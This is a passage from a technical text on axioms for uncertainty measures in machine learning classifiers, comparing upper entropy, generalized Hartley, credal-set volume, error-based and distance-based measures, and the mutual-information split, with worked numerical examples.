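The zero version is also weak, because it doesn't require uncertainty to be positive when the credal set contains more than one distribution. A measure that is always zero satisfies all six axioms on the 2025 list. Bronevich and Rozenberg's weak sensitivity condition would rule out this measure, because it allows a value of zero only for a single distribution. None of the three lists includes that condition.

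The classical theorems that single out Shannon entropy rely on the chain rule or on additivity and subadditivity, all of which concern outcomes with several parts. Someone who considers these axioms irrelevant to classification needs another reason to choose entropy over, say, the probability that the best guess is wrong. The two measures can rank predictions differently. For example, the distribution (0.6, 0.4, 0) has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 40% chance of error, while (0.65, 0.175, 0.175) has an entropy of 1.28 bits and a 35% chance of error. To avoid mistakes, a classifier should set aside the first case before the second, but ranking by entropy would set aside the second first.

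Entropy can also be justified without considering joint outcomes. Suppose a forecaster must choose one distribution q and loses −log₂ q(x) if the outcome is x. Vu and colleagues cite Walley's result that the highest-entropy distribution in a credal set has the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. For the urn, this distribution is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Its expected loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits however the red and green balls are divided, which equals the upper entropy. Upper entropy is therefore a natural measure of total uncertainty if the aim is to predict probabilities well under logarithmic loss. If the aim is to name the right class, a measure based on errors is better justified. Hüllermeier and colleagues derive one for two classes from a separate set of axioms.

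### Axioms about joint outcomes

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* considers subadditivity and additivity less relevant to prediction because the outputs "are generally not product spaces", meaning that a class label does not usually consist of two variables. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* leaves both axioms out because they concern how uncertainties combine, whereas the paper is about single predictions.

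This argument is sound for a single label. When a predictor labels an image as a cat, a dog or a truck, there are no marginals to compare, so the axioms impose no condition. With only two classes, they impose almost none even if we write each label as a pair of values. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* checks subadditivity on a label space of two pairs, in which each variable determines the other. Both marginals are then copies of the joint credal set, so subadditivity only requires U to be at most 2U, which is true of any non-negative measure.

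However, Ramer's uniqueness theorem for GH depends on these joint axioms, as does the many-lamps argument that upper entropy is the only measure satisfying Harmanec's list. Without them, upper entropy plus GH satisfies the remaining axioms on the 2022 list just as well as upper entropy alone does, unless the list fixes the maximum at log K. The square of GH satisfies the remaining axioms on the 2025 list just as well as GH does. A researcher who drops the joint axioms therefore can't use them to justify choosing one of these measures.

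Some predictors do have outputs with several parts. Suppose two networks predict whether the tags "person" and "bicycle" apply to a photograph, and both give each tag a probability of one half. The first network gives probability one half to both tags applying and one half to neither, while the second gives one half to each tag applying alone. This is the earlier example of two coins with an unknown connection. GH is zero for each tag and 0.83 bits for the pair.

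The example also refutes the statement in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* that GH satisfies all six axioms on the 2025 list. GH is subadditive only on belief functions, and the hull of an ensemble often does not come from a belief function. The earlier two-urn example showed that GH is also not additive under strong independence, which the paper assumes when it proves additivity for its own measure.

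GH can still be used for tagging even though it fails subadditivity here, because the distributions in the credal set disagree only about how the tags combine. Upper entropy, which measures total uncertainty, is subadditive, so the sum over the tags is never lower than the value for the full combination. In this example it is 2 bits for the pair and 1 bit for each tag. With twenty tags, this upper bound requires only twenty marginals, while there are more than a million combinations.

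Choosing examples for people to label is another joint problem. Hofman and colleagues describe the usual test, active learning, in which a learner repeatedly picks a subset of unlabelled cases and trains on their labels. Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and for each of two photographs, one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. If each network treats the two photographs' labels as independent, the credal set for the pair contains all mixtures of the networks' two joint distributions.

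| In bits | One photograph | Sum for the two | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper entropy | 1 | 2 | 1.68 |
| GH | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

GH is no larger for the pair than for one photograph, because the only doubt in both cases is about which network is right. Someone who scores the photographs separately would count this doubt twice and might pay for two labels when one would reveal nearly as much. Adding up epistemic uncertainties can therefore overstate the total, as it does here, or understate it, as with the tags.

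For text, the chain rule matters more than additivity over independent parts, because each word depends on the words before it. Manchingal built a language model that outputs a belief function for each token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure the uncertainty of a whole sentence, we have to combine the uncertainties of its tokens, and simply adding them can give the wrong result if the credal sets come from an ensemble.

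Suppose two language models each give "yes" and "no" probability 1/2 as the next word. The first model gives a single word probability 1 after "yes" and splits the probability equally between two words after "no". The second model does the reverse. As with the two boxes described earlier, the upper entropies of the two steps add up to 2 bits, but the upper entropy of the two words together is only 1.81 bits. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* leaves structured prediction, in which an output has several connected parts, to future work.

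### Older axioms missing from all three lists

Monotonicity under mapping applies to single labels as well as joint ones. Users often merge classes, for instance when a doctor wants to know only whether a skin lesion is malignant. The entropy gap can rise after a merger, as it does when blue and green are combined in the urn example. A doctor who used the gap to measure the classifier's epistemic uncertainty might then conclude that it is greater for the simpler question. This is a stronger objection to the gap than the supposed failure of monotonicity.

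Expansibility requires that a measure of uncertainty keep the same value when we add a class that the predictor rules out. Without it, we could not compare the uncertainty of two classifiers with different lists of classes, even on inputs where both rule out all but the same few classes.

Label independence is reasonable when all mistakes are equally bad. It is less suitable when some classes are closer together than others. If the classes are stages of a disease, doubt between stages 1 and 2 may matter less than doubt between stages 1 and 4. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* suggests measures for such cases that use the distance between classes and are not label-independent.

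### The requirement about extreme points

The 2026 list adds the requirement that a measure can be calculated by optimising over only the extreme points, or corners, of the credal set. For an ensemble of M networks, the convex hull of the outputs has at most M corners, each the output of one network. A measure that meets the requirement can therefore be calculated without searching the mixtures of those outputs.

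The reason for the requirement is computational. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* also presents it as a matter of principle, since the result should not depend on how someone describes the interior of the set. But a credal set is determined by its corners, so every measure defined on credal sets already has this property.

A convex function on a credal set reaches its maximum at a corner, and the paper uses this to prove that its own distance-based measures of total and epistemic uncertainty meet the requirement. Entropy is concave, so its minimum is at a corner but its maximum may not be. If one network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9), each output has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the mixture halfway between them has 1 bit. Using only the corners would give this ensemble an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, the same as if both networks had output (0.9, 0.1). The requirement therefore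 excludes upper entropy, which satisfies more of the traditional axioms than any other measure on credal sets.

A measure can meet the requirement and still be slow to compute. GH arguably meets it, because each lower probability in its formula is the minimum of an event's probability over the corners. But the formula includes a lower probability for every event, and 100 classes give about 10³⁰ events.

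*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* acknowledges that measures based on corners may also be more sensitive to a single badly calibrated network, since that network's output is likely to be a corner. The table compares the four entropy and Hartley measures on credal sets in general.

| Property | S^∗ | S_∗ | GH | S^∗ − S_∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a single distribution | Shannon entropy | Shannon entropy | 0 | 0 |
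| Monotonicity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity under mapping | yes | yes | only for belief functions | no |
| Subadditivity | yes | no | only for belief functions | no |
| Extreme points suffice | no | yes | yes, but over all events | no |

### Why volume works only for two classes

*Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* examines the most obvious measure of epistemic uncertainty, the size of the credal set. With two classes, a credal set is an interval and its volume is the interval's length, which is proportional to GH. This length is bounded, continuous and monotone, and it is zero only when the set contains a single distribution.

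With three classes, the distributions form a triangle and volume becomes area. The urn's credal set is a line segment, so its area is zero even though the proportion of red balls is unknown. The hull of any two networks' predictions also has zero area. In general, distributions over K classes fill K − 1 dimensions and the hull of M networks' predictions has at most M − 1, so an ensemble with fewer networks than classes always has zero volume. For example, if ten networks sorted images into 100 classes, their epistemic uncertainty as measured by volume would be zero for every image.

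Volume satisfies the core axioms despite this fault. For any number of classes K, volume in K − 1 dimensions is bounded, continuous and monotone, and it is zero for a single distribution. But it violates weak sensitivity and expansibility. Expansibility fails because an interval of distributions over two classes has positive length, but becomes a segment with no area when we add a third class that the predictor rules out.

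Measuring each set in its own dimension instead, using length for segments and area for triangles, violates both monotonicity and continuity. It violates monotonicity because total ignorance about three classes has an area of 0.87, while total ignorance about only two of them has a length of 1.41. It violates continuity because the measure approaches zero as a triangle gets thinner, then jumps to the length of a segment when the triangle collapses into one. According to the paper, another repair, which replaces a flat set with a full-dimensional one of similar volume, isn't continuous either.

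Volume is also unstable when there are many classes. The paper proves that as the number of classes grows, most of a credal set's volume lies close to its boundary. Suppose two training procedures produce credal sets of the same shape, but one is 5% smaller in every direction. Its volume is 5% smaller with two classes, 37% smaller with ten, and more than 99% smaller with 100. The exact boundary of a credal set is often arbitrary, so a measure should not depend on it this strongly.

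### Predictors that output belief functions

Manchingal scores the random-set neural network's predictions on individual images by the entropy of the pignistic distribution and by the width of the credal set, which is the gap between the lower and upper probability of the predicted class. A separate score for comparing models adds a multiple of non-specificity to the distance between the prediction and the correct label. Manchingal reports that entropy closely follows the network's confidence in its top class, whereas non-specificity hardly correlates with that confidence.

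Pignistic entropy is 1 bit both for a prediction with all its mass on {cat, dog} and for one with mass 0.5 on each animal, so it cannot distinguish them. It also violates monotonicity.

The width measure separates these two predictions, but it is not monotone either, because the predicted class can change. Suppose the masses are 0.15 on {cat}, 0.5 on {cat, dog} and 0.35 on {truck}. The pignistic probabilities are 0.4 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.35 for truck, so the prediction is "cat" and the width is 0.5. Moving the 0.15 from {cat} to {cat, dog} makes the evidence less specific. Cat and dog then have 0.325 each, so the prediction changes to "truck" and the width falls to zero. GH rises from 0.5 to 0.65 bits, as it should.

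GH is easy to calculate for this kind of predictor, because only the sets that carry mass contribute. A network that uses the ten single classes and 20 larger sets needs at most 30 terms, not 1,023. The calculation is even simpler for conformal prediction, a method that rates how well each class fits the earlier data and outputs the set of classes that fit well enough. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* treats these ratings as a belief function whose sets are nested. If the sorted ratings are α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α_K, with α₁ = 1 and α_(K+1) = 0, then

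GH = Σ (α_j − α_(j+1)) log₂ j

Ratings of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 for three classes give masses of 0.6 on the top class, 0.3 on the top two together and 0.1 on all three. GH is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.585 = 0.46 bits.

Upper entropy can also be computed efficiently. The algorithm described earlier has to find the event with the highest belief per outcome, and Vu and colleagues show how to do this without comparing all events. We pick a trial value λ, find the event A with the largest Bel(A) − λ|A|, and use that event's belief per outcome as the next λ, repeating until no event has a positive difference. For the urn, we start with the whole set's belief per outcome, λ = 1/3. Blue has the largest difference, 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17, so the next λ is 0.5. No event has a positive difference for this λ, so blue has the highest belief per outcome.

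For belief functions, finding the best event for a given λ is equivalent to a standard network-flow problem, so the running time is polynomial in the number of classes and the number of sets that carry mass. The approach also works for other 2-monotone lower probabilities, though more slowly. It does not cover every ensemble, because the lower probabilities of a hull need not be 2-monotone, and those of the two tagging networks are not.

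## Can a measure for predictors be derived from axioms of its own?

For classifiers with two classes, Hüllermeier and colleagues proved that only one measure of total uncertainty satisfies their six axioms about intervals of probabilities. Its value is the highest error rate that the best single guess can have. Some extensions of this measure to more than two classes satisfy lists of axioms, but many other measures satisfy the same lists.

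### Six axioms for two classes

With two classes, a credal set is an interval [a, b] of possible probabilities for one of them. The axioms for a measure U are:

- Complete certainty: U(0, 0) = U(1, 1) = 0.
- Complete uncertainty: U(0, 1) = 1.
- Symmetry: U(a, b) = U(1 − b, 1 − a), so swapping the classes changes nothing.
- Isometry: moving both ends outwards by δ always has the same effect, wherever the interval lies and however wide it already is.
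- Shift-invariance: when an exactly known probability changes, the effect on U depends only on how much closer to 1/2 it gets.
- Equal importance: shifting by some amount and widening by the same amount at each end have the same maximal effect.

The theorem is that U(a, b) = min(1 − a, b).

By symmetry, we need to consider only intervals whose midpoint is at most 1/2. Let f(x) be the uncertainty of an exactly known probability x, so that f(0) = 0. Under shift-invariance, moving from x to x + y has the same effect as moving from 0 to y, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). A straight line, f(x) = cx, solves this equation. We can produce any interval by widening its midpoint, and isometry makes the effects of successive widenings add up, so widening by δ at each end adds c′δ. An interval with midpoint μ and half-width δ therefore has uncertainty

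U = cμ + c′δ

The interval [0, 1] has μ = δ = 1/2, so complete uncertainty requires c + c′ = 2. Equal importance requires c = c′, so both slopes are 1 and U = μ + δ, which is b, the upper end of the interval. If the midpoint is above 1/2, symmetry gives U = 1 − a. In both cases, U is the smaller of b and 1 − a.

The proof in Hüllermeier and colleagues takes derivatives, which assumes that U is smooth, although none of the axioms guarantees this. Additivity alone does not make f linear, because f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) also has discontinuous solutions. Requiring that uncertainty never be negative excludes them, because f can then never decrease, and the only additive functions that never decrease are linear. The same requirement keeps the effect of widening from falling without limit, which makes that effect linear too.

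Much of the result depends on shift-invariance, which rules out Shannon entropy because entropy rises more steeply near 0 than near 1/2. Anyone who accepts this axiom has in effect already decided that the uncertainty of a known probability is proportional to the chance of a wrong guess.

Equal importance is a choice of normalisation. Without it, the measures that are monotone and never negative are the weighted averages

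c × min(1 − a, b) + (1 − c) × (b − a), with c between 0 and 1.

At c = 0 this is the width of the interval, which is GH. An unknown coin gets 1 whatever the value of c, while a fair coin gets c/2. The sixth axiom sets c = 1, which determines how much more uncertain an unknown coin is than a fair one. Bronevich and Klir's axioms left this open. 1 is the highest value of c compatible with monotonicity. With a higher c, a spam probability of exactly 0.3 would count as more uncertain than one known only to lie between 0 and 0.3.

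### The worst-case error of the best label

The two emails from earlier had spam probabilities in [0, 0.3] and [0.3, 0.6]. For the first, the label "not spam" is wrong up to 30% of the time and "spam" up to 100%. For the second, "not spam" is wrong up to 60% of the time and "spam" up to 70%. The measure is the smaller of the two maximum error rates, which gives 0.3 for the first email and 0.6 for the second. This is the right order for prediction, whereas the entropy gap reverses it and GH gives the emails equal values.

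The value also shows whether the choice of label is settled, meaning that one class dominates the other by being more probable under every distribution in the credal set. Hüllermeier and colleagues obtained the formula from a score that Antonucci, Corani and Gabaglio had used in 2012 to choose which examples to label. Each class has a lowest ratio of its probability to the other's over the credal set, and the score u is the larger of these two ratios. It is 7/3 for [0, 0.3] and 2/3 for [0.3, 0.6]. The measure equals 1/(1 + u), so it is below 1/2 exactly when one class dominates.

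It also splits into two parts:

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a)

The term min(a, 1 − b) is the error rate under the most favourable distribution in the interval, and Hüllermeier and colleagues use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The width b − a measures epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric and epistemic parts are 0 and 0.3 for [0, 0.3], and 0.3 and 0.3 for [0.3, 0.6]. Each part can be interpreted separately, whereas the older splits of upper entropy always define one part as the remainder.

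The corresponding entropy-based sum, lower entropy plus GH, is not monotone, because it can fall when the interval widens. It is 0.47 bits for a probability of exactly 0.1 but only 0.1 bits for the interval [0, 0.1], where lower entropy is zero. The error-based sum never falls when the interval widens, because the lowest error rate cannot decrease by more than the increase in the interval's width.

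Hüllermeier and colleagues also follow the measures as evidence about a coin accumulates, using a standard model in which h heads in n tosses give the interval from h/(n + 2) to (h + 2)/(n + 2). The interval's width, 2/(n + 2), depends only on the number of tosses, so after ten tosses the epistemic part is 0.167 whatever the results. The total is 0.583 if five of the ten tosses are heads and 0.25 if nine are. The entropy gap would be about twenty times as large with nine heads as with five.

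The aleatoric part never exceeds 1/2, while the epistemic part can reach 1. Hüllermeier and colleagues find this difference "a bit peculiar". They explain that someone who doesn't know the distribution must also allow for randomness, but someone who knows the outcome is random may know the distribution exactly. They also concede that rating an unknown coin as more uncertain than a fair one makes more sense for describing knowledge than for prediction, where a fair coin is already close to the worst case.

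### Random guesses and other losses

As described earlier, upper entropy can similarly be interpreted as the lowest expected logarithmic loss that a forecaster can guarantee. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004), Grünwald and Dawid trace this result to Flemming Topsøe's work in the 1970s and extend it to other losses. They define the generalised entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve when the distribution is known. For logarithmic loss this is Shannon entropy. For zero-one loss, which counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, it is 1 minus the largest probability.

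They treat the choice of an action as a game in which Nature picks the distribution from a convex set. Under broad conditions, the highest generalised entropy in the set equals the lowest worst-case expected loss the decision maker can achieve. For zero-one loss, this equality holds only if the decision maker may pick a label at random. If the spam probability is in [0.3, 0.6], choosing the label by a fair coin toss gives a 50% chance of error whatever the true probability, while the best fixed label, "not spam", has a chance of error of up to 60%.

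| Guaranteed loss | [0, 0.3] | [0.3, 0.6] | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss, in bits | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate, random labels allowed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error rate, one fixed label | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

If a classifier may choose its label at random, the error rate has the same value for every interval that contains 1/2, as upper entropy does. The measure min(1 − a, b) separates a fair coin from an unknown one only because it assumes a fixed label, which suits a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. For someone who can randomise, expected error alone is no reason to consider the unknown coin worse than the fair one. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor reject worst-case reasoning, and note that it has problems of its own.

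Losses can also measure epistemic uncertainty directly. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* starts from a scoring rule, a loss for probability forecasts. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. The expected loss of forecasting q when p is true then consists of the generalised entropy of p and an excess due to the wrong forecast:

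L(q, p) = H(p) + D(q, p)

For a credal set, the paper defines aleatoric uncertainty as the range from the lowest to the highest H(p) in the set. Epistemic uncertainty is the largest D(q, p) for any two members of the set, which is the most someone can lose by believing one member when another is true. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence under logarithmic loss and the squared distance between the two distributions under the Brier score.

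| Scoring rule | [0, 0.3]: aleatoric | [0, 0.3]: epistemic | [0.3, 0.6]: aleatoric | [0.3, 0.6]: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, in bits | 0 to 0.88 | infinite | 0.88 to 1 | 0.28 |
| Brier | 0 to 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.42 to 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Zero-one | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 |

The logarithmic value for [0, 0.3] is infinite because a forecast of zero has an infinite loss if the message is spam. The measure is therefore unbounded. Neural networks do not output exact zeros, but very small probabilities still give very large values.

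Zero-one loss gives [0, 0.3] no epistemic uncertainty because every distribution in the interval makes the same label the best choice, even though the outcome is uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that this loss is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that a wrong forecast can do as well as the true distribution. The resulting measure is not continuous. When b passes 1/2 in the interval [0.3, b], the value jumps from 0 to 0.4, because someone might now choose "spam" when its probability is only 0.3.

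For every proper rule, the epistemic measure is monotone and is zero for a single distribution. Of the three rules in the table, only the Brier score also makes it both bounded and continuous. But the Brier version gives the two intervals the same value, as GH does, so it does not show which message has a doubtful label.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* also suggests adding the two parts, for those who accept an additive total. With zero-one loss, the total for [0.3, 0.6] ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, but even the worse label, "spam", is wrong at most 70% of the time. The upper total is too high because it adds the randomness at a probability of 0.5 to the excess loss at a probability of 0.3, and the true probability can't be both.

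### Distances to certainty for more classes

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* extends the two-class measure by using distances between distributions. It uses integral probability metrics, which compare the expected values of a chosen set F of test functions:

d(p, q) = max over f in F of |E_p[f] − E_q[f]|

We can think of each test function f as a bet that pays f(x) if the outcome is x. Two distributions are far apart if some bet in F has very different expected payoffs under them. If F consists of one bet on each event, paying 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, then d is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over single outcomes.

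For a credal set Q, with δ_y for the prediction that class y is certain, the paper defines:

- Total uncertainty: the smallest value, over the classes y, of the largest distance from δ_y to any member of Q.
- Aleatoric uncertainty: the set of values that the distance to the nearest certain prediction takes for the members of Q.
- Epistemic uncertainty: half the largest distance between two members of Q.

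The total-variation distance from p to δ_y is 1 − p(y), so the definitions become:

Total = 1 − max_y (lower probability of y)

Aleatoric = the set of values 1 − max_y p(y), for p in Q

Epistemic = ¼ max Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|, for p and q in Q

Total uncertainty is again the worst-case error of the best fixed label. Suppose two ensemble members give the earlier forecasts, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The lower probabilities of the classes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the best fixed label is x2 and total uncertainty is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The average forecast, however, favours x1. Epistemic uncertainty is ¼ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2.

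The aleatoric values range from 0.4 to 0.64. The minimum comes from the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the maximum comes from a mixture of the two forecasts, (0.36, 0.36, 0.28), in which no class is much more likely than the others. Finding the maximum generally requires optimising over mixtures, but the other quantities can be computed from the members alone. For ten networks, computing epistemic uncertainty takes 45 pairwise comparisons, regardless of the number of classes.

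With two classes, these formulas reproduce the 2022 measure, except that epistemic uncertainty is half the width of the interval. The total is then the lowest aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic value. With three classes, this sum is an upper limit on the total. For the two forecasts, the sum is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, while the total is 0.7.

The factor of one half guarantees that epistemic uncertainty never exceeds total uncertainty. It is unnecessary for total variation but necessary for distances between ordered classes. Suppose the classes are four stages of a disease, and we choose test functions that change by at most 1 from one stage to the next. The distance between certainty of stage 1 and certainty of stage 4 is then 3. If one network is certain of stage 1 and another of stage 4, predicting stage 2 is wrong by at most 2 stages, so the total uncertainty is 2. The full distance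 would exceed this total, but half the distance is only 1.5.

### What the distance axioms leave open

The total and epistemic measures satisfy all of the paper's own five axioms, described in the previous section. The lower end of the aleatoric range is not monotone, and the upper end does not generally meet the extreme-point requirement. Moving a credal set without changing its shape leaves the epistemic measure unchanged, so it avoids the entropy gap's dependence on location.

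With total variation, the measures also satisfy some of the older axioms that are not on the list. Merging classes cannot raise either measure. Total uncertainty is subadditive, because the chance of getting at least one of two labels wrong is at most the sum of the chances of getting each one wrong. It is not additive, since it is 0.5 for one fair coin and 0.75 for two independent ones. Epistemic uncertainty is zero only if the credal set contains a single distribution. It is not subadditive, because for the two fair coins with an unknown connection it is zero for each coin but 0.5 for the pair.

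Each suitable set of test functions gives a different measure that satisfies the five axioms, so the axioms don't determine a unique measure. The two-class theorem doesn't determine a unique extension to more classes either. The distance-based total is one extension, and another extends the dominance score by comparing each class with its strongest rival. Both equal min(1 − a, b) when there are only two classes, but they can differ when there are more. For the two forecasts, the dominance extension gives 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 instead of 0.7. For a uniform distribution over three classes, it gives 0.5, because no class has a more probable rival, whereas the distance-based total is 0.67, the chance of a wrong guess.

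Because the total is based on the worst case, one bad ensemble member can also distort it. Suppose nine networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "truck" 0.001, while a broken network is certain of "truck" for every image. The lower probability of "cat" is then zero, so "truck" becomes the label with the highest lower probability and the total is 0.999. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier build credal sets only from members whose likelihood on the training data is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's, which can exclude such a network.

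### Maximum mean imprecision

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* measures epistemic uncertainty from the lower and upper probabilities alone. It values a bet with the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities. For a bet that pays 0, 1 or 2, the integral is the probability that the payoff is at least 1 plus the probability that it is 2. Lower probabilities give a cautious value and upper probabilities give an optimistic one. Maximum mean imprecision is the largest difference between the optimistic and cautious values of any bet in F.

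This difference can be large even when every distribution gives a bet the same expected payoff. For the two coins with an unknown connection, suppose a bet pays 1 for each head. Its expected payoff is 1 under every distribution in the credal set. But the lower probabilities of "at least one head" and "two heads" are 0.5 and 0, and the upper probabilities are 1 and 0.5. The cautious value is therefore 0.5 and the optimistic value 1.5. The distance-based measure avoids this problem by comparing the distributions themselves. The two approaches give the same result if the lower probability is 2-monotone or if F contains only bets on events.

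When the bets are on events, maximum mean imprecision equals the largest probability gap described earlier, which is twice the epistemic measure in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*. It is therefore 0.4 for the two forecasts.

The main theorem about axioms in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* gives conditions for the six axioms the paper lists. Boundedness, continuity, monotonicity and a value of zero for a single distribution hold for any set of bounded test functions. Subadditivity requires a 2-monotone lower probability and test functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), with one term for each variable. Their expected values depend only on the marginals, so the measure becomes subadditive by ignoring all dependence between the variables. If the variables are also strongly independent, additivity holds too.

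The version with bets on events, which the paper uses for classification, is not of this form, and it violates subadditivity even for belief functions. Suppose each of three sensors has a one-third chance of being the one that reports a fault. The first cannot distinguish faults 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 2 and 3. The measure is 2/3 for the fault alone and 0 for the sensor, whose probabilities we know. For the fault and the sensor together it is 1, because an event that includes exactly one of the two possible faults for each sensor could have any probability from 0 to 1. GH is subadditive here, with 1 bit for the fault and 1 bit for the pair. This failure does not matter for single labels, but it means the classification version does not have all six properties.

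Calculating the largest gap directly requires checking 2^K events for K classes. The paper therefore derives an upper bound that needs only the K single classes:

maximum mean imprecision ≤ 1 − Σ_x (lower probability of x)

To obtain the bound, we give each class its lower probability as mass and put the remaining mass ε on the whole set. The resulting credal set contains the original one, and every event except the impossible and certain ones has a gap of exactly ε. By monotonicity, the measure of the original set is at most ε.

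The bound is exact for an ensemble of two networks. With more networks it can be loose, because each class may have its lowest probability in a different network. For example, three networks that output (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) have a maximum mean imprecision of 0.5, but the bound is 1.

For ensembles, however, the exact calculation takes little computation, because the identity with the total-variation distance reduces it to pairwise comparisons between networks. The linear bound remains useful if the predictor outputs only lower probabilities for single classes, or if the ensemble is so large that comparing every pair is too slow.

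The calculation is even simpler for conformal prediction, where each class has a rating and the highest rating is 1. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* proves that maximum mean imprecision then equals the second-highest rating. For the earlier ratings of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.4, because the top class has a lower probability of 0.6 and an upper probability of 1. GH also depends on the third rating. Conformal prediction researchers already used the second-highest rating as a score under another name, so in this case the credal theory gives a new justification for an existing measure.

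*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* interprets this score as total uncertainty, although the same formula measures epistemic uncertainty for an ensemble. The ratings reflect randomness in the labels as well as errors in the model and the limited amount of data used to calibrate it. The paper also proves that for common methods of predicting a number instead of a class, the corresponding credal set is the same for every input. Any measure on that credal set therefore gives hard and easy cases the same value, whatever axioms it satisfies.

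## What happens when the predictor outputs a distribution over distributions?

A second-order distribution describes how probable each possible distribution is, which a credal set does not. Researchers have proposed separate lists of axioms for uncertainty measures on second-order distributions, but they disagree about what the axioms should require.

### The mutual-information split

The standard measure of total uncertainty is the Shannon entropy of the average prediction, p̄. It is the sum of two parts:

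H(p̄) = average of H(p) + I

The average entropy of the individual predictions p counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, I, as epistemic uncertainty. The remainder is the mutual information between the outcome and the network, which is how much, on average, learning which network is right reduces uncertainty about the outcome. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this split as arguably the most common entropy-based approach in machine learning.

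Suppose ten networks estimate the probability that an email is spam. If five of them output 0.1 and five output 0.9, the average prediction is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If nine output 0.1 and one outputs 0.9, the average is 0.18, the total is 0.68 bits and the mutual information is 0.21 bits. The gap between upper and lower entropy is 0.53 bits in both cases because the credal set is the same.

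Mutual information cannot exceed that gap, because p̄ lies in the credal set and no prediction in the set has entropy below the lower entropy. The channel capacity described earlier is the largest mutual information that a second-order distribution on a credal set can have.

The average entropy can misstate how random the data are. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and that it depends on what the learner knows. In one experiment, ten networks trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 had an average entropy of 0.71, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With all the training data, it was 0.05. The images and labels were no less random, so most of the 0.71 came from a lack of data.

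### Two lists of axioms

Wimmer and colleagues proposed six axioms for measures on second-order distributions. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) changed some of them and extended the list to nine. One axiom concerns mean-preserving spreads, which make the predictions more extreme without changing their average, as when 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.1 and 0.9. Another concerns location shifts, which move every prediction by the same amount.

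| Axiom | Wimmer and colleagues | Sale and colleagues | Credal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | yes | yes | Non-negativity |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero if one distribution is certain to be right | yes | yes | Zero for a single distribution |
| Epistemic uncertainty is highest for | the uniform second-order distribution | an equal mixture of certain predictions, compared with others that have no aleatoric uncertainty | The set of all distributions |
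| Total uncertainty is highest for the uniform second-order distribution | yes | yes | Maximum for total ignorance |
| A mean-preserving spread never lowers uncertainty | epistemic and total | epistemic only | Monotonicity |
| Uncertainty rises as the mean moves towards equal probabilities | aleatoric and total | aleatoric, but only at the extremes | None |
| A location shift leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | yes | yes | None |
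| Neither part exceeds the total | no | yes | Follows from disaggregation |
| Total uncertainty is subadditive | no | yes | Subadditivity |
| Total uncertainty is additive for independent parts | no | yes | Additivity |

An axiom based on mean-preserving spreads replaces the one based on set inclusion, but the two can give different results for the same ensemble. If five networks output 0.1 and five output 0.9, adding an eleventh that outputs 0.5 leaves the credal set unchanged but lowers mutual information from 0.53 to 0.48 bits, because one more prediction agrees with the average. Like set inclusion, the spread axiom cannot rank most pairs of inputs, because two second-order distributions rarely have the same mean.

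The two axioms marked "None" have no counterpart in the lists for general credal sets. The closest axiom is Hüllermeier and colleagues' isometry axiom for two classes, which requires that widening an interval have the same effect wherever the interval lies.

The axiom about moving the mean is questionable when there are more than two classes. Wimmer and colleagues measure closeness to equal probabilities by the sum of the absolute differences. By this measure, (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) is slightly closer than (0.65, 0.2, 0.15), but its entropy is lower, at 1.12 bits compared with 1.28. Shannon entropy therefore violates the axiom even for exactly known distributions.

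### Which axioms mutual information violates

The table gives the mutual-information split for six second-order distributions of the probability of spam. "Or" means the two values are equally likely. The last two columns are alternative measures of epistemic uncertainty.

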